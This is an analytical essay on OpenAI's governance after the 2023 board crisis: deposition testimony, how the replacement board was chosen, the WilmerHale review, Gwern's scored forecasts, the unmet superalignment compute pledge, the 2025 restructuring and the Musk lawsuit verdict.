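Sutskever's testimony about Toner is even more awkward for Mowshowitz's account. Sutskever testified that he found it strange that she had published the paper, and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed her possible departure with Altman and "at least at one point" had supported it. Altman had therefore not simply made up his objection, since Sutskever shared it despite being the person who most wanted Altman gone.

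At the same time, this makes the threat to the board look more real. With Sutskever and Brockman, Altman would have had three of six votes, one short of what he needed to remove Toner. If she had resigned, he would have had three of five, a majority. It is hard to see why Sutskever would have wanted to lose her vote, since he was waiting for a board less friendly to Altman. He may have changed his mind about her, or he may not have been thinking about votes at that moment.

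It also matters whether Altman lied to get rid of her. A press report that a commenter quoted under Mowshowitz's "Facts from a Weekend" said that he had approached directors one by one, and that when they compared notes, some felt he had falsely told others they supported her removal. A person familiar with Altman's side admitted that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied that he had tried to manipulate the board. Asked in his deposition about his own conversation with Altman, Sutskever did not remember the specifics. In March 2024 Mowshowitz wrote that Altman "seems to have lied" to directors about this. By November 2025 he was stating it as fact, though the deposition had not confirmed it.

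By then he had also retreated considerably from his claim that "Altman started it". He now wrote that Sutskever and Murati "came at the king" for very good reasons, and that this combined with Altman's attempt to oust Toner. He blamed the failure largely on their refusal to explain themselves to the staff, and especially on Murati, who did not back the board "after setting things in motion". He nevertheless presented the deposition mainly as confirming what he had said before.

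The order of events in October 2023 is still unclear. Toner testified that the decision to fire Altman began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. In 2024 Sutskever's lawyer had denied that he approached the board about Altman. If Sutskever went to Toner before Altman began working to remove her, the directors were already moving towards firing Altman when he gave them another reason to. If Sutskever went to her afterwards, Mowshowitz's original version could still be largely right about the three independent directors, even though Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for much longer.

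## Whether the new board was a check on Altman

The settlement left Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to handle the complaints about Altman, regardless of who moved first in October 2023. They would oversee the review, pick the next directors and decide what to change in the structure. How much anyone could expect them to restrain Altman depends partly on who chose them, and messages that came out at the 2026 trial show part of how they were chosen.

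### Choosing the initial board

On 21 November 2023, the day of the agreement in principle, Altman discussed possible directors in a text thread with Nadella, Kevin Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The candidates' names were blacked out in an earlier release of the thread, but the full version became public when Nadella testified, and GeekWire reported on it.

The Microsoft executives discussed more than a dozen board candidates. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud. He suggested Bing Gordon, a veteran of the games industry, but backed off when Nadella pointed out that Gordon had ties to Amazon. On the stand, Nadella acknowledged that he had objected to both because of their links to Microsoft's AI competitors. His own suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation.

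By the evening Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not on the board. Smith thought Summers was smart but "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman hardly defended the choice. He wrote that he would accept it given his conversations with Summers and the position they were in, added "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

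Musk's lawyers argued that the thread shows how much influence Microsoft had over a charity's board, though it had no formal role there. The objections to Greene and Gordon are their best evidence, since Nadella was looking after Microsoft's commercial interests. Desmond-Hellmann did join the board the following March. Altman's part is awkward too, because he had been dismissed as chief executive and was helping to choose the people who would supervise and investigate him.

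But the thread suggests that the initial board was a compromise that Altman disliked and Microsoft tolerated, not a friendly board that Altman had hand-picked. None of the people Microsoft's executives suggested was among the three members, and Smith's objection to Summers failed. "I'd accept it" sounds like a response to another side's offer, which fits Platformer's reporting that the old board had won a say in the choice.

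Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored the candidates Nadella suggested. The board had the legal right to do so, but Microsoft was offering jobs to the whole staff that week, and the directors risked losing the company if they ignored his choices. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of these candidates had a background in safety, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board mature enough that OpenAI would not "blow up".

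### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms before choosing WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings. WilmerHale's lawyers had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, its advisers and OpenAI executives.

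WilmerHale concluded that the directors fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because they were worried about product safety or security, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances or what it had told investors and customers. It criticised them for acting quickly, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

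That last phrase sets a low standard. A board may have good reason to replace a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it, and the summary does not say whether Altman had misled anyone. WilmerHale also judged that the old board's announcement, which said Altman was not "consistently candid", accurately recounted the directors' decision and reasons. This confirms that they gave their real reasons, but not that those reasons were true. Fortune (2024) noted that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust. Taylor nevertheless announced that the board had unanimously found Altman and Brockman to be "the right leaders for OpenAI".

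Mowshowitz responded in "The Board Expands" under the heading "The Investigation Probably Was Not Real". His main evidence was a Washington Post report in which one person interviewed by WilmerHale said the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. Mowshowitz argued that if the complaint is that a chief executive punishes people who cross him, an investigator who offers no confidentiality cannot be very interested in finding out whether it is true. The argument is sensible, but it relies on one anonymous witness. Gwern had heard the same about confidentiality, possibly from the same person, and had also heard that the review covered only the firing.

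The reviewers heard the case against Altman. Toner and McCauley wrote in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The investigators also interviewed Sutskever. In his 2025 deposition, he said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence. That carries some weight because he wrote the memo against Altman. He also said he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

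More damaging evidence came in April 2026, in a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Mowshowitz discussed it in *OpenAI #16* (2026) and called the investigation "mostly fake". By his account of the article, Altman got Taylor and Summers to focus on narrow questions of possible criminality, and the review never produced a report. Tech Brew's summary of the article says more specifically that there was no written report. OpenAI's summary of the review is consistent with this, since it mentions several briefings to the committee but no document.

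Altman told the magazine he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members said doubts about the review might require another investigation, so even some of the people responsible for supervising Altman were apparently not satisfied with it.

In November 2023 Mowshowitz feared that the new directors would either never learn the truth or learn it and keep it to themselves. The public still cannot tell which happened. In March 2024 he conceded to Gwern that the review had restrained Altman somewhat. Altman could not be sure what the lawyers would find, or rule out that Taylor and Summers were serious, so he had to be careful for a few months.

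### The directors who followed

OpenAI announced the first new directors together with the review's findings. They were Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board, but Brockman did not.

Mowshowitz wrote that the fight was "largely over", less than four months after he had called it "far from over". As far as he could tell, none of the three women joining the board understood AI technically or had ever expressed a view on its risks. The old board had included Sutskever, Brockman and Toner, who could question what Altman told them about the technology. He thought D'Angelo came closest to being able to do this on the new board. He expected busy directors from big organisations to let Altman do as he liked unless something went wrong.

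Mowshowitz did not think Altman controlled the new directors. None had known close ties to him, no investor had a seat, and the new directors had the standing that the old board lacked. Mowshowitz thought that in a crisis, Altman might find them harder to predict than the people he had defeated. But he was pessimistic about the board's ordinary supervision. He wanted it to add at least one technical expert besides Altman and one strong advocate on existential risk, and he said he would watch how many obvious Altman allies, such as Brockman, it added.

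The board has since met part of that request. GeekWire's list of the nonprofit's directors in May 2026 includes Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on the safety and robustness of AI models; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor. Brockman and Simo are not on it. Simo had left the board and joined OpenAI as a senior executive under Altman. Nobody on the list is the kind of existential-risk campaigner Mowshowitz had in mind.

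Summers left for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. In November 2025, after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, he said he was "deeply ashamed" and withdrew from public commitments. He resigned from OpenAI's board two days later (Fortune, 2025). The board lost the director whom Smith had thought too risky and Altman had accepted reluctantly.

The most recent additions to the board, in July 2026, were David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) called the appointments the clearest sign yet in OpenAI's governance that it was preparing to list its shares.

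### Gwern's forecasts

Gwern was more pessimistic than Mowshowitz. In *An OA update* (2024), written just before OpenAI announced the results of the review, Gwern declared that Altman had won and gave probabilities for seven predictions, which makes Gwern's claims easier to check than Mowshowitz's.

| Forecast, March 2024 | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Altman is still chief executive on 1 June | 85% | Correct |
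| The new board includes Altman | 60% | Correct |
| Sutskever leaves or has a clearly smaller role by the end of the year | 90% | Correct: he left in May |
| Murati leaves or has a clearly smaller role by the end of the year | 75% | Correct: she left in 2024 |
| OpenAI does not release the full report | 85% | Correct, though there was reportedly no written report to release |
| Serious work on Altman's chip-factory plan continues | 75% | Unclear: the forecast has no deadline or measure |
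| Microsoft's observer seat becomes a voting seat | 25% | It did not: Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024 |

This is a good record. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. Lower is better. Gwern's score is about 0.06 for the six forecasts with clear outcomes, while answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. But some of the questions were fairly easy by then, because The New York Times had just named Murati and Sutskever as sources of the complaints.

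Gwern expected Altman's loyalists to replace the outside directors gradually, until he had a majority that could survive one or two defections. This prediction matters most for control of OpenAI, but Gwern put no number on it. The board's membership shows little sign of such a replacement. Of the six directors who served alongside Altman in March 2024, four were still there in May 2026, and Summers was one of the two who left. Simo's move fits the prediction better, since Gwern had already named her as the most likely of the three to have ties to Altman. Instacart had come through Y Combinator, which Altman later ran.

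Tech Brew reported in 2026 that Altman's allies had filled the board. That may be right even if the directors weren't his friends when they joined, because they could have become allies later. Taylor has defended Altman consistently since the review, and sat beside him on the call when the two presented its findings to reporters.

### Sutskever, Leike and the promised computing power

Mowshowitz had also said he would watch whether Sutskever and Leike got the resources they needed. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised their "superalignment" team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

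Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Sutskever testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and he founded Safe Superintelligence that year. Leike wrote publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

According to the New Yorker passages Mowshowitz quotes, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it actually received between one and two per cent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of it was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the promise had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved the better hardware for profitable work.

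The two percentages are not directly comparable. OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. As the company bought more chips, the promised amount became a smaller share of its total. But Murati reportedly answered that OpenAI could not keep the promise, not that Leike had misread it.

The failure began under the old board, which had over four months to enforce the promise before it fired Altman. The new board had less than six months before Sutskever and Leike left. But it was supposed to be an improvement on the old one, and the two people leading OpenAI's most ambitious safety project left during its tenure. By the standard Mowshowitz set in November 2023, this is the new board's clearest failure.

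### The 2025 restructuring

Taylor had promised to "enhance the governance structure", and the first improvements were ordinary ones. In March 2024 OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and extra board committees, including one on mission and strategy. None of these changed who held power over whom. Mowshowitz doubted that a hotline could make up for a chief executive who, as he saw it, regularly misled the people around him.

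The large change came in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. According to the New Yorker article, the Foundation holds 26 per cent of the company, and all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

The Foundation has much more formal power than a 26 per cent stake would usually give it. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It also has a safety and security committee, chaired by Kolter, that can stop the company from releasing a model. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.

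Mowshowitz had complained in "The Battle of the Board" that directors who disagreed with Altman could do little except fire him. On paper, a committee that can hold back one product fixes this by letting them object without threatening the whole company, since staff are unlikely to resign in large numbers over a delayed launch.

The main reason for doubt is that the Foundation's board and the company's board have nearly the same members. The Foundation can replace the company's directors, but this power means little if its own board members would have to remove themselves. Altman sits on both boards, and only Kolter sits on the Foundation's board alone. The body that is supposed to put the mission first therefore consists almost entirely of people who also have to run a business that needs investors' money, and each of them has to keep the two duties separate in their own mind.

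Mowshowitz mostly objects to what the nonprofit gave up. In *OpenAI #16* he calls the conversion "the second largest theft in human history" and complains that investors received their uncapped profits "in exchange for nothing". Previously, returns above the investors' caps belonged to the nonprofit, which now owns a fixed share of the company instead.

OpenAI replies that the Foundation is one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. At the company's valuation of $852 billion in May 2026, a 26 per cent stake would be worth about $220 billion. Whether the stake was a fair exchange for the old profit caps depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. If profits never go far beyond those caps, the nonprofit has probably done well. If AI becomes as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected, most of the gains that the caps would have reserved for the charity will go to other shareholders. The size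 of the stake also doesn't address the worry about control.

The outcome could have been worse for the nonprofit. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. State officials provided the clearest public restraint on OpenAI's leadership in these years, and there is no comparable public example of the new board overruling Altman.

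### The verdict and the planned listing

Musk asked a federal court to go much further by undoing the for-profit structure, removing Altman from the board and awarding damages to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not control it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

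On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties as a charity.

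OpenAI won the case, but the court did not decide whether it had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jurors answered questions only about the three-year time limit, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quoted him as warning of a precedent "to loot charities". His chances look poor. The judge pointed out that the timing was a question of fact, which appeals courts are reluctant to reopen, and that substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

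The verdict removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public. In June OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying in an interview that the company had work to do on safety and alignment first (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). By 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was also seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after a higher valuation attracted less interest than it had hoped (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

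Listing OpenAI's shares publicly would make Altman harder to remove, whatever the Foundation's formal rights. In 2023 a planned share sale gave employees a financial reason to want him back. Outside investors would then have the same reason, and directors who fired him would see the market's reaction within minutes.
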